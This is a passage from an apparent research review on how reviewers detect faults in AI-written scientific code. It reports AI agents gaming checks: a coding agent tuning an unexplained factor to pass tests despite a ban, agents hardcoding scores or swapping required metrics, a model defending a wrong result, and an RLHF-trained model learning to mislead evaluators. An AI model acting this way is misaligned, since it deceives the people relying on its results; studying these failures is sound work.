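Long programs can also have faults that aren't in any single line. One function may return a distance in one unit while another, hundreds of lines away, expects a different unit. Each looks right by itself, so the reader has to remember the first while reading the second to notice the mismatch. This gets harder as agents write larger programs. In *spectroxide*, Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma (2026) present a cosmology package of about 14,500 lines, all written by Claude, which is nearly 29 times as long as the average CodeScientist program. They validated it against limiting cases with exact solutions, published spectra and precomputed tables.

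### Fifteen problems in CLAX-PT

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) documents in detail a case in which an expert had good tests as well as the code. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, while it wrote CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The work took 12 days and 57 sessions. An established program called CLASS-PT computes the same quantities, so the agent could compare every function with reference values.

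Nguyen counted 15 problems. The agent fixed ten by itself. When a test failed, it compared intermediate values with the reference until it found where they diverged, then corrected the code there. Most of these problems were slips in copying a method. A matrix was in row order where a library expected column order, a grid had linear spacing where it needed logarithmic spacing, and several tables of coefficients were incomplete. An expert could have found some of these by reading the code, but much more slowly.

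In two further cases, Nguyen sped up the repair by noticing that a result had the wrong size. In one, the error was a stray factor of *h*³, where *h* is the Hubble constant in units of 100 km/s per megaparsec. Since *h* is about 0.7, this factor makes a result about a third of the correct size. Multiplying a curve by a constant doesn't change its shape, so comparing shapes didn't reveal the error.

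The last three problems needed a physicist. The largest concerned a faint ripple in the clustering of galaxies, left by sound waves in the early universe. Large-scale motions of matter blur this ripple. The program models the blurring by multiplying the ripple by e^(−Σ²*k*²), where *k* is larger for smaller scales and Σ sets the amount of blurring. The agent designed the program assuming that Σ is the same in every direction, but in maps of real galaxies the blurring depends on the angle to the line of sight, because astronomers infer distances from velocities. The program's fixed tables of coefficients can represent a polynomial in that angle but not an exponential.

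So no choice of coefficients could have worked, yet the agent spent 33 sessions adjusting them. Errors in the direction-dependent outputs ranged from 8% to 86%, and each fix improved one output while making another worse. When Nguyen asked in general terms whether the design could represent the physics, the agent reaffirmed the design. Once Nguyen named the missing idea, blurring that depends on direction, the agent rebuilt that part of the program in one session, and the errors fell to 1–2%.

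Two outputs still failed their tests. The agent multiplied a correction term by a number α, tried values between 0 and 1, and kept 0.27, which brought all nine outputs within 1% of the reference, so every test passed. Nguyen had banned fudge factors in writing, but the agent treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula. Nguyen asked whether α corresponded to anything in the theory or came from CLASS-PT, and it did neither. Setting α to zero pushed other errors above 1%, which showed that α was compensating for a defect elsewhere. The proper repair took three lines and applied the direction-dependent blurring in one more place, without a tuned number.

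Nguyen counts rejecting α and finding the right formula as separate problems, and writes that the tests missed all three problems that needed a physicist. Strictly, they missed only α. The other two made tests fail, one of them for 33 sessions, but the tests didn't show why. So the physicist correctly rejected one piece of code that had passed every test and diagnosed two failures. The rejection is closest to what a reviewer does, and it began with a question any reader could ask about an unexplained constant. The diagnoses needed someone who already understood the theory, but a reviewer who only has to pass or fail a program can do without them.

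This is a single project, and Nguyen assigned the credit partly from memory. The row-by-row list in the appendix doesn't quite match the totals, and Nguyen accepts that a stricter count would give 13 problems. Nguyen intervened mainly when the agent was stuck, so the record doesn't show how often a physicist's hunch would have led to wrong changes in a working program.

### Are AI-written faults harder to spot?

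Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that mistakes in AI-generated code are harder to spot than mistakes in human code. People make mistakes for many reasons, such as a lapse of attention, a misapplied rule or overconfidence, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the programmer has a good chance of noticing them. A language model produces a likely continuation of what came before, so its code tends to look right even when it is wrong. Spinellis adds that people check automated systems less carefully than they should. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) argues that model-written code looks equally confident throughout, so reviewers get no hint about where to focus.

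The best support for this view is faults that look more conventional than the correct code. In SciCode's fluid-flow problem, for example, three models substituted textbook equations. Schwartz reports that Claude kept returning to textbook conventions even when he made it write down the ones he wanted. A reviewer who scans for anything odd will pass such code and might object to a correct version.

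On the other hand, consistent names, layout and structure should make code easier to read and leave the reader more attention for the science. Measurements give this only modest support. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, compared human code with code from five recent models on 2,735 tasks and found the two about equally readable overall. The models' code had its own problems, including needless complexity, redundant comments and unfamiliar library functions. The readability scores came from a statistical model, and for most of the tasks the researchers had removed every solution that failed a test, so the result is weak evidence of how easily people find faults. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, found AI code simpler and more repetitive, but also more likely to contain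 unused constructs, much like CodeScientist's unused graph.

Readability also depends on the reader. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners correctly understood model-written code in 32.5% of 160 tasks, and they were more likely to fail when the code contained bugs. Working scientists should do better, but many have no more formal training in programming than these students.

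Later repairs are at most weak evidence of how many faults reviewers miss. *From Observation to Explanation* (Rahman, 2026) reports that 49.1% of the changes people later made to agent-written code were corrections, compared with 37.9% for human-written code. Reviewers may have missed more faults in the agents' code, or the agents may have made more of them.

There seems to be no published experiment comparing how many naturally occurring mistakes reviewers find in code written by models and by people. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) comes closest. Each of its 35 participants wrote one short Java method by hand, produced another with the help of a language model, and saw only the task description for a third. They then searched all three programs for faults that the experimenters had planted. They found 88.5% of the faults in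 code they had written, 80.0% in code they had produced with the model, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. False alarms were also more common in the unseen code, where 12.7% of the places they marked as faulty were correct, compared with 2% to 3% in the other two programs.

Familiarity explains these gaps better than AI authorship, because a language model had also written the unseen code for two of the three tasks. One participant found the unseen program easier to follow and attributed this to a human author, but a model had written it. The planted faults were small alterations, such as a flipped condition or a count off by one, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model's own mistakes are more plausible. Still, participants did worst on code they hadn't seen before, and an expert who opens a stranger's program is in the same position, as CodeDistiller's expert was 50 times for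 each model.

Telling reviewers that a model wrote the code may not help much. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The label made the reviewers look at the more complex passages for up to 60% longer. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers take as a sign that the reviewers read no more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure whether the extra time helped reviewers find more faults.

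## What can an expert judge from results and figures?

Output is quicker to examine than code, and a domain expert often knows much of what it should show. Someone who has studied a material for years knows roughly how dense it is and how it behaves when heated, so they can reject a result that contradicts this without finding the faulty line of code. Accepting a result because it matches what they expect is riskier, because every check on output misses some kinds of error.

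### What each check catches and misses

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) is one of the more detailed records of such checks. It describes how a researcher with no training in fluid mechanics or heat transfer used GPT and Claude to simulate the growth of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. In this process, methane flows through a hot tube and leaves carbon on copper foil. The researcher couldn't judge plausibility from experience, so the team set numerical criteria for each stage of the work. This is a single case, but it shows how a simulation can pass one check and fail another.

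Checking units means confirming that a formula gives, say, a speed in metres per second. This catches a missing factor that has units of its own, such as a time or an area, but not a missing 2 or π. It also can't detect a wrong number in the right place, and most programs store numbers without their units. One of Claude's versions used 12 as the molar mass of carbon where the formula needed 0.012 kilograms per mole, so the value was 1,000 times too large.

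Some quantities can't be negative, so a wrong sign is easy to spot. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, describes a program for reconstructing CT scans that assumed the scanner had turned through 360 degrees when it had turned through 180. The image had doubled edges that anyone could see, and a count showed 5,326 negative values, which are impossible for X-ray absorption. But many errors don't produce negative values, and in a figure whose colour scale starts at zero, negative values look like empty space.

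Estimating the order of magnitude catches large errors whatever their cause. In another version of Claude's simulation, graphene covered 98.5% of the surface within half a second. Dividing the number of places for carbon atoms on the foil by the rate at which carbon arrives gives a time on the order of 100 seconds. The simulated growth was about 200 times too fast because Claude had inverted the formula for gas density. When the researcher questioned the result, Claude defended it three times with a coherent argument about the relative speeds of reaction and gas flow. A reviewer who reads a program's summary of its results may meet the same kind of argument.

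The version that grew graphene too fast conserved mass almost to the limit of the computer's precision. A conservation check shows whether a program has lost or created material, but a program can pass it while moving carbon from the gas to the foil 200 times too fast.

An expert can check a limiting case, where part of the problem is removed and the correct answer is obvious. Both assistants at first used a transport equation that holds only for gas of constant density, although heating from 300 to 1,273 kelvin makes the gas expand about fourfold. Their plots showed low methane around the foil, where a real reaction would also use it up, and Chiang and He conclude that visual inspection alone can't reliably distinguish this error from a real reaction. With the reaction switched off, the methane concentration should be the same everywhere, so any remaining shortage reveals the mistake. This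 test can't detect a fault in the reaction itself, such as growth that is 200 times too fast.

Trends are the easiest thing to read off a figure, but they depend on shape, not scale. Gas in a tube flows fastest in the middle, and one of the team's criteria was that the speed there should be twice the inlet speed. GPT's simulation passed with an inlet speed of 14.6 metres per second, when the correct value was 3.45, because the check covered the structure of the flow, not its absolute speed. The error remained after 13 further prompts.

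A reviewer could have found the mistake with a calculator. The gas supply of 100.5 cubic centimetres per minute at standard conditions becomes about 1,750 cubic centimetres per second at the tube's low pressure and 300 kelvin. Dividing this by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres gives 3.45 metres per second. The same calculation at the furnace temperature of 1,273 kelvin gives 14.6 metres per second, so the mistake probably came from using that temperature.

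Plausibility checks can also lead an expert to reject correct results. In the corrected simulations, the gas speeds up from 3.45 to about 27 metres per second. Heating alone accounts for a factor of about four, and the gas also accelerates as it squeezes past the foil, but the increase would look wrong to someone used to working with liquids.

### A diffusion coefficient three times too large

A plot can look perfect despite a constant-factor error. Suppose an agent writes a program that simulates lithium ions moving through a solid battery material and calculates their diffusion coefficient *D*, which measures how quickly they spread. In three dimensions, an ion's average squared distance from its starting point after a time *t* is 6*Dt*. The program instead uses 2*Dt*, the formula for movement along a line, so every value of *D* comes out three times too large.

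The usual figure plots the logarithm of *D* against 1 divided by the temperature. The points fall on a straight line, and its slope gives the energy that an ion needs to jump from one site to the next. Tripling *D* adds ln 3 (about 1.1) to every logarithm, so the line moves up but keeps its slope.

If the energy is 0.5 electronvolts, *D* might rise from 6.3 × 10^−12 m²/s at 600 kelvin to 7.9 × 10^−10 at 1,200 kelvin. The faulty program gives values three times as large, 1.9 × 10^−11 and 2.4 × 10^−9. The sign, units, trend and energy are all correct. An expert also has little reason to question the size, since diffusion coefficients differ between solids by many powers of ten. But the time an ion takes to cross a grain is proportional to 1/*D*, so the program would predict crossing times a third of the correct length.

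A test with a known answer exposes the fault. In this test, a particle jumps 10^−10 metres every 10^−12 seconds, each time in a random direction along one of the three axes. Its average squared distance grows by 10^−20 m² per jump, so *D* should be 10^−20 / (6 × 10^−12), or about 1.7 × 10^−9 m²/s. The faulty program returns 5.0 × 10^−9. The test takes only minutes, but the reviewer has to run the code on new input. Comparing the original result with a published value for the same material would also expose the fault, if that value is accurate to better than a factor of 3.

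### Three comparisons from CodeDistiller

Jansen and colleagues also tested whether CodeDistiller's examples helped an agent do research. They gave CodeScientist 60 materials science problems, once with only general code examples (the baseline) and once with a relevant CodeDistiller example added. For the 50 problems that both versions completed, the domain expert and an LLM judge compared the code, raw results and reports without knowing which version had produced them. Both usually preferred the work done with the added example. The paper gives reasons for three of these preferences, though it isn't clear whether the expert or the LLM judge wrote them. The errors they describe differ greatly in how easily a reviewer could see them.

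The easiest error to see involved solids made of germanium, antimony and tellurium. The baseline used a generic formula for the forces between atoms, with no values fitted to these elements, and the simulated solids lost 80% to 93% of their volume. That would make them 5 to 14 times denser and bring neighbouring atoms to about half their original distance or less. Any materials scientist who saw those volumes would reject them, and so would most other people. But the reviewer needs to see the volumes, because a picture of the atoms scaled to fit the frame might look normal.

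The version with the CodeDistiller example used a model of atomic forces based on quantum-mechanical calculations and got volume changes between −16% and +75%. The written comparison calls these changes physically reasonable, but a 75% expansion increases every distance by about a fifth, which is a lot for a solid. The expansion may be harmless if the starting structure was only a rough guess, but a reviewer who saw this result alone should ask about it. That question is easy to skip when the result is compared with a 93% collapse.

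Another problem required a model that predicts whether molecules are toxic. With the example, CodeScientist used 6,258 real compounds from Tox21, a public collection of toxicity tests. The baseline made up its data by copying 20 hand-picked molecules many times.

A plot might not reveal that the test data contains molecules the model was trained on. The usual figure shows how well a model does on data held back from training. If the program copied each molecule 50 times and then held back a random fifth of the rows, the chance that a given molecule was missing from the training data would be 0.2^50, or effectively zero. The model could memorize the answers, and its curve would look excellent. An expert might distrust such a good score or ask how many different molecules the data contained, but reading the code would immediately show the copying.

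In the last comparison, CodeScientist had to calculate the atomic size difference of an alloy of aluminium, titanium, vanadium and niobium. The formula is δ = √(Σ *c*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ/*r̄*)²), where *c*ᵢ is the share of element *i*, *r*ᵢ is its atomic radius and *r̄* is the average radius. The baseline reported 3.60%, and the version with the example reported 5.428%. Both numbers are plausible, so an expert could dispute either only by comparing it with a reference value.

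The stated reason for preferring 5.428% is that the program used established libraries, which probably have more reliable data. But for equal parts of the four elements, the formula gives both numbers, depending on which standard table of radii the program uses:

| Radii, in units of 10^−10 m | Al | Ti | V | Nb | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metallic radii | 1.43 | 1.47 | 1.34 | 1.46 | 3.60% |
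| Slater's empirical radii | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.45 | 5.43% |

So the baseline's number probably doesn't come from a bug. Metallic radii are based on the spacing of atoms in metals, so they are at least as natural a choice for an alloy. A reviewer who compared the result with a published value based on one table could wrongly fail a program that had correctly used the other.

### Programs that run and solve the wrong equations

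In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI-written simulations run without solving the intended problem. They used MOOSE, the open-source simulation platform also used in the graphene project. Each block in a MOOSE input file represents something specific, such as an equation term or a boundary condition, so a program can reconstruct the equations from the file and compare them with the intended ones.

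Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each wrote input files for 220 problems. After repairs based only on feedback from running the code, 74% to 83% of the files ran, depending on the model. But about half of the files that ran, or 39% to 40% of all files, scored below 0.85 out of 1 for agreement with the intended equations and conditions. A file could count as running if it showed no error for two seconds, so some of these simulations might never have produced a result to review.

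Repairing the code can change the problem it solves. When a block refers to something undefined, a model often deletes the block, which removes the error message. If that block described change over time, the program calculates only a final, steady state. Any agent that revises its code until it runs, as CodeDistiller's does, could make the same repair.

Song and colleagues illustrate the problem with five faulty simulations of a substance spreading through a rectangle with a round hole in it. All look believable, but an expert who knew the intended problem might catch some of them. In one, the edge of the hole absorbs the substance when it should let nothing through, so the concentration drops near the hole. Another starts from the wrong distribution, which matters less as the substance spreads, so a picture from late in the run might look right. A third goes straight to the steady state,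 and a single picture can't show that the earlier stages are missing. The figure also scales every result to a common range, which removes any information about absolute concentrations.

The 39% to 40% figure suggests that a reviewer of such code should expect many programs that run but are wrong. It doesn't measure how often experts accept wrong code, because no experts were asked to review the 220 simulations.

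Tables of results can be just as misleading, especially if the agent also wrote the code that calculates its score. In *gwBenchmarks*, Islam, Wadekar and Zhou (2026) gave 15 agent configurations eight tasks from gravitational-wave astronomy and recalculated the scores with code that the agents couldn't change. Claude Opus 4.7 had tested one of its models on only 20 validation samples. Several agents had replaced the required measure of error with a simpler one, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted placeholder models for four tasks, with the scores written directly into the code. A reviewer who saw only the reported numbers would have had little chance of noticing these problems.

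A figure can also make an inaccurate model look adequate. For one task, Opus 4.7 wrote a formula for the gravitational waves from two merging black holes. Its curve follows the overall shape of the reference, growing to a peak and then dying away, but Islam and colleagues report that it is much less accurate than other methods. On a harder waveform task, the best model's error was about 30 times the target. The error measure compares normalized waves, so a constant factor in their height, like the factor of 3 in the lithium example, wouldn't affect it.

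*WorldSolver* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write solvers for rendered physical scenes, scores visual fidelity separately from physical plausibility. Leading agents struggled to produce solvers that ran, and struggled even more to achieve visual fidelity and physical plausibility.

### How scientists say they check AI-generated code

In the survey described earlier, O'Brien and colleagues found that researchers most often checked AI-generated code by running it, and rarely used automated tests or a colleague's help. More experienced programmers didn't report noticeably different methods from beginners.

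The respondents also rated how confident they were in their evaluation of the AI's output. Their confidence was not reliably associated with which methods they reported or how many they used. It was higher among people who were confident in the AI tool (a correlation of 0.33) and among those who thought they could do the task alone (0.30). Some respondents may have left out checks they did, which would make any real link between method and confidence look weaker. Trust in the tool may also partly replace checking. Either way, a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to how thoroughly they checked.

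Interviews give a better idea of what such checks miss. O'Brien interviewed 14 scientists for the earlier study and looked at some of their conversations with AI tools. Eleven said they ran the code and inspected its output, and most were confident they could catch errors. But the conversations contained several errors that they had missed, at least at first.

One scientist asked ChatGPT for a program that followed the signal-processing steps in a published paper. The program smoothed the data over a window twice as long as it should have been. It also had a section labelled as merging events that were close together, but that section didn't merge anything. The scientist noticed nothing unusual until the interviewer asked. Too much smoothing is hard to see in a plot because it mostly makes the signal look cleaner.

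Another scientist asked ChatGPT to choose between two attention checks for participants in an online experiment. ChatGPT recommended one for its style and error handling, and the scientist used it. Both would have run normally, but one told participants to turn up the volume and try again, while the other allowed up to two more attempts without mentioning the volume.

In a third case, ChatGPT added a feature to a camera-control program and removed the lines that switched the camera on. The scientist found out the next day because there were no recordings from the night. Missing output is hard to overlook, but by the time the scientist noticed it, the night's data were lost.

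Four of the scientists also relied on the AI tool's own explanations to decide whether code was right. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks like this, made within the exchange between a scientist and an AI tool, from checks that use independent evidence. Running the code and looking at its output also belong to the first group. Independent checks were less common in the survey, with only 7.5% of accounts mentioning a comparison with an earlier or known result and 1.2% mentioning checking the mathematics by hand. Most respondents used chat tools, and agents that write and run their own tests may have changed these habits since.

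The right amount of checking depends on the task, so O'Brien and colleagues don't conclude that scientists check too little. In 56 of the 100 accounts that involved making a figure, respondents mentioned looking at the result, and one called the task "literally visually validated". If someone asks for thicker lines or different colours, looking at the figure is a complete check. It isn't enough when the figure is evidence for a calculation, as it usually is in a review of scientific code.

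## How many errors do reviewers miss in a fixed time?

Researchers can count the errors that reviewers miss only if they know where the errors are. They have used code in which earlier readers found errors, programming problems that come with thorough tests, and code in which they planted errors themselves. Of the two experiments closest to time-restricted review, one gave teams of researchers seven hours to examine a published analysis, and the other gave students ten minutes to judge a short program.

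### Seven hours with a published study

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team received a social science article with its data and code and had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results by running the original code, list any coding errors, and propose and run up to two extra statistical checks.

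The 33 human-only teams could not use AI. The 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. The 35 AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article, code or data themselves.

The trial used 12 studies from leading journals. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), the organizers chose only studies in which they already knew of errors. They used only errors that nobody had made public, because ChatGPT might have learned about public ones in training. They also told every team to look for errors.

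| Average result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes needed to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Known errors missed (approximate) | 78% | 82% | 93% |

An error counted as major if it could in theory affect the claim the team was checking. The last row of the table is partly calculated from figures reported by Brodeur and colleagues. They found that the average team missed 84.6% of the known errors. After adjusting for differences such as team size, they found that AI-assisted teams missed 4.2 percentage points more than human-only teams, and AI-led teams missed 15.1 points more. Together, these figures imply that human-only teams missed about 78%.

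The two AI groups are mainly of historical interest because they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o between February and November 2024. Newer systems are much better at reproducing results, though that is a different skill from finding errors. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex could reproduce a large share of social science findings in a set of 221 tasks. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an AI workflow that matched its benchmark estimates exactly whenever it could get the materials, although people had to extend its rules as new kinds of failure appeared.

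The human-only group's results are still informative because people haven't started reading code faster since 2024. Its 78% miss rate is far higher than that of the Java experiment described earlier, in which participants missed about a third of the faults planted in a short program they had never seen. A published analysis has more code than that program, and its errors often involve the meaning of the data.

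### Reproducing a result without noticing its errors

Nearly all the human-only teams reproduced the published numbers, even though every study contained known errors. Running the original code on the original data repeats the code's mistakes. A reviewer who reruns an AI-generated program and gets the same output therefore learns that the result is stable, but learns very little about whether it is correct.

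The working paper gives examples of major errors. A study of terrorism in Europe applied the inverse hyperbolic sine to each country's rate of attacks. This function turns zero into zero, but the data gave countries without attacks a positive value. The same study recorded zero attacks for some countries before they joined the European Union. It should have marked those values as missing, because its source covered only members.

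In a study of housing discrimination, the variable for people of colour was zero both for people recorded as white and for those recorded as "other". The study also used city names as categories without correcting misspellings or inconsistent capitals, so one city could count as several. None of these errors stops a program from running. The impossible positive values are the easiest to catch, because a reader who knows the function can find them by looking at the transformed data. A reader has to know which countries the source covered and when each joined to catch the false zeros.

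### How far to trust the 78%

Some differences between the trial and a typical expert review raise the miss rate, and others lower it. The participants had less reason to try hard than a paid reviewer, because everyone became a co-author whatever their team achieved. They also divided their time between three tasks and could leave early. About 73% of the human-only teams included at least one student. But the participants worked in groups, had most of a day, and knew they were supposed to find errors, which are advantages that a single expert judging dozens of AI-generated programs lacks.

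The list of known errors probably makes the teams look better than they were, because it contains only what earlier readers found, and they were more likely to find the easy errors. If the studies also contained errors that nobody has noticed, the teams missed a larger share of the total than the figures show.

The number of major errors found also varied widely among human-only teams. The standard deviation was 2.57, about twice what chance alone would produce if every team were equally likely to find errors. With 33 teams, the 95% confidence interval for the average of 1.70 is roughly 0.8 to 2.6. Human-only teams using the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than all other groups, which raised the average considerably.

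Deciding what counts as an error also took judgement. In the working paper, the human-only teams found 1.36 major and 1.42 minor errors on average, compared with 1.70 and 1.00 in the published version. The three groups ranked the same for major errors in both versions, but for minor errors the AI-assisted teams moved from second place to first.

The working paper gave one possible explanation for the AI-assisted teams' poor record on major errors, which was that some teams relied on ChatGPT too much, since teams that used it less had found more errors. The published results do not support this. In that version, teams that used ChatGPT less had found fewer errors, and the difference was not statistically significant. The gap between the human-only and AI-assisted groups in the share of known errors missed is small and may be zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 percentage points fewer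 to 14 more.

Across all three groups, the average team reported 0.68 false alarms and about 1.9 real errors. A reviewer can therefore also be wrong to fail a program over a supposed error, though the trial didn't ask teams for a verdict on the whole study.

The 78% is the share of errors missed, but a reviewer needs to find only one serious error to reject a program. If a program contains *k* errors and a reviewer has a 22% chance of finding each, independently of the others, the chance of finding none is 0.78^*k*. This is 78% for one error, 47% for three and 29% for five, so a badly broken program is much more likely to fail a review than one with a single error. The real chances of finding nothing are probably higher for programs with several errors, because a reviewer who misses one error is more likely than average to miss the next.

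### What a day of review costs

Brodeur and colleagues cite an estimate of about $365 for reproducing one study, averaged over ten top economics journals. The American Economic Association spends about $750 per article on the work of its data editor, who checks that authors' code and data reproduce their results. Those sums don't pay for a search for every error. If three researchers worked the full seven hours at $50 an hour, their review would cost $1,050, and by the trial's figures they would miss more than three-quarters of the known errors.

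### Ten minutes with a short program

An early experiment used a time limit much closer to what someone reviewing many programs could give each one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited ten computer science or electronic engineering students experienced in Python. The students read a programming problem and a language model's program for solving it, and had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests that came with the problem, 34 on average.

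The students passed 29.6% of the wrong programs. Their overall error rate, which also includes correct programs they failed, was 31.3%, so they probably rejected correct programs about as often as they accepted wrong ones.

The researchers then trained the model to win approval. They had too few human verdicts to train on, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. They chose this reward after a pilot study in which the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After the training, the students approved 47.9% of the wrong programs. The share of all programs they approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs hardly changed.

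The students spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, compared with 540 before the training, and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. But wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of a student's three to five tests, whereas those from the original model typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that the students wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

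For comparison, the researchers trained another version of the model to pass the full set of tests. When its programs were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that the easy training target was the main cause.

The 29.6% doesn't estimate how often scientists approve wrong code, because the students weren't domain experts, the programs were solutions to puzzles with exact answers, and the model was small even for 2024. With only ten students, the rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

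How the rise came about is more relevant to scientific code, because CodeDistiller's screening by an LLM judge could have a similar effect without any training. If the judge and the human expert look for the same signs of success, the wrong programs that pass the judge will tend to be ones the expert would also pass. Nobody has measured how large this effect is in CodeDistiller.

### Reading speed, checklists and second readers

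Software engineers have studied this kind of review, which they call inspection, for decades. Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had professional programmers and students look for faults by reading code or testing it. The professionals found more faults by reading than by either of two testing methods, but reading had no such clear advantage among the students. The readers wrote down what each small part of the program did, combined these descriptions, and compared the result with the specification, which is a much stronger procedure than a quick look at a program and its figures.

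Reading speed also matters. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed records of programmers who reviewed their own work during a training course. Those who read faster removed a smaller share of the defects, even after the analysis accounted for differences in ability. The programmers chose their own speed, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment in which researchers set it.

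A reviewer with ten minutes to read an average CodeScientist program of 506 lines would have 1.2 seconds per line and no time to examine the output. An hour would allow about seven seconds per line. At that pace, reading the 14,500 lines of the cosmology package spectroxide would take nearly 29 hours.

AI agents can produce research output faster than people can review it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of coding agents work for a few weeks on problems in optimization and physical science. They estimate that fully reviewing the resulting notes, drafts, proofs and code would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

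In *Testing the Value of Checklists in Code Inspections*, Hatton (2008) found no evidence that checklists helped industrial engineers find more faults, but pairs of engineers found clearly more faults than individuals. The checklists covered programming faults, so a list of scientific checks, such as units and limiting cases, might still help a domain expert.

If one team finds 22% of the known errors, as in Brodeur and colleagues' trial, two teams working independently should together find 1 − 0.78², or 39%. Five teams should find 71%, and it would take ten to pass 90%. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that every error is equally easy to find.

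Peer reviewers of manuscripts also miss many errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues planted major errors in medical papers and sent the papers to a journal's reviewers (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). On average, the reviewers reported only a minority of the errors, and brief training made little difference. They were reviewing text rather than code, so their miss rate doesn't apply to code review.

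Experimenters who plant errors know exactly how many planted errors there are to find, but a planted error may be more or less noticeable than a natural one. Brodeur and colleagues used natural errors instead, and their list of them was incomplete.

### Why the finds slow down

Reviewers find the easy errors first. The remaining errors are fewer and harder to spot, so reviewers find fewer in each additional hour.

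A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a reviewer finds error *i* at an average rate of λᵢ per hour. The chance of having found it after *t* hours is 1 − e^(−λᵢ*t*), and the expected number of errors found is the sum of these chances over all errors. Consider a program with ten errors. Five are easy, with a rate of 2 per hour, so each takes half an hour to find on average. The other five are hard, with a rate of 0.1 per hour, so each takes ten hours on average.

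| Hours of review | Easy errors found | Hard errors found | Total | New finds per extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 0.3 |

The reviewer finds nearly five errors in the first hour but needs about 16 hours to find nine. The rates are invented, and real errors don't fall neatly into two groups, but any mixture of easy and hard errors produces a similar slowdown.

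The slowdown makes it risky to end a review when new errors stop turning up. In this example, a reviewer who has worked for four hours has a 72% chance of finding nothing in the fifth. On average, more than three errors remain at that point, though the reviewer could easily conclude that the program is clean.

A given reviewer may never find some of the hard errors, however long they read. For example, a scientist who doesn't know that a standard variance formula can fail in computer arithmetic won't find that fault by reading longer. For such an error, λᵢ is zero, and only a different reviewer or a different kind of check can reveal it.

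### Estimating the errors that nobody found

If two people review the same program independently, their results can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists use the same method to count animals such as fish. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 6 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12 errors, or half. If the second reviewer was equally likely to find any error in the program, the 10 errors on the second list should also be about half of the total, so the total is about 20. The two reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so they missed about 4. In general, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of errors that each reviewer found and *m* is the number that both found.

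The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard formula for its uncertainty gives a 95% interval with an upper limit of about 25 errors in total, so anywhere from zero to nine errors could remain unfound.

A more serious problem is that reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the program really contains 30 errors, and 10 of them are too subtle for either reviewer. Of the other 20, one reviewer finds 12 and the other finds 10. If they work independently, about 12 × 10 / 20 = 6 errors should appear on both lists. These three counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 20 errors with 4 unseen, but 14 are unseen.

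The estimate can be too low even when every error can be found. If both reviewers have the same chance *p*ᵢ of finding error *i*, and *N* is the true number of errors, the estimate tends toward *N* times the square of the average *p*ᵢ, divided by the average of *p*ᵢ². This equals *N* only if all errors are equally easy to find, and is smaller otherwise.

Wen and colleagues report two figures which suggest that reviewers often miss the same errors. Different students' verdicts on the same programs had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with actual correctness. If the students had made their mistakes independently, their verdicts would have had a correlation of only about 0.49², or 0.24, with each other. Assuming that both figures come from comparable programs, the students were often wrong about the same ones. The students judged whole programs rather than listing errors,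 but two reviewers who are misled by the same program are probably misled by the same fault.

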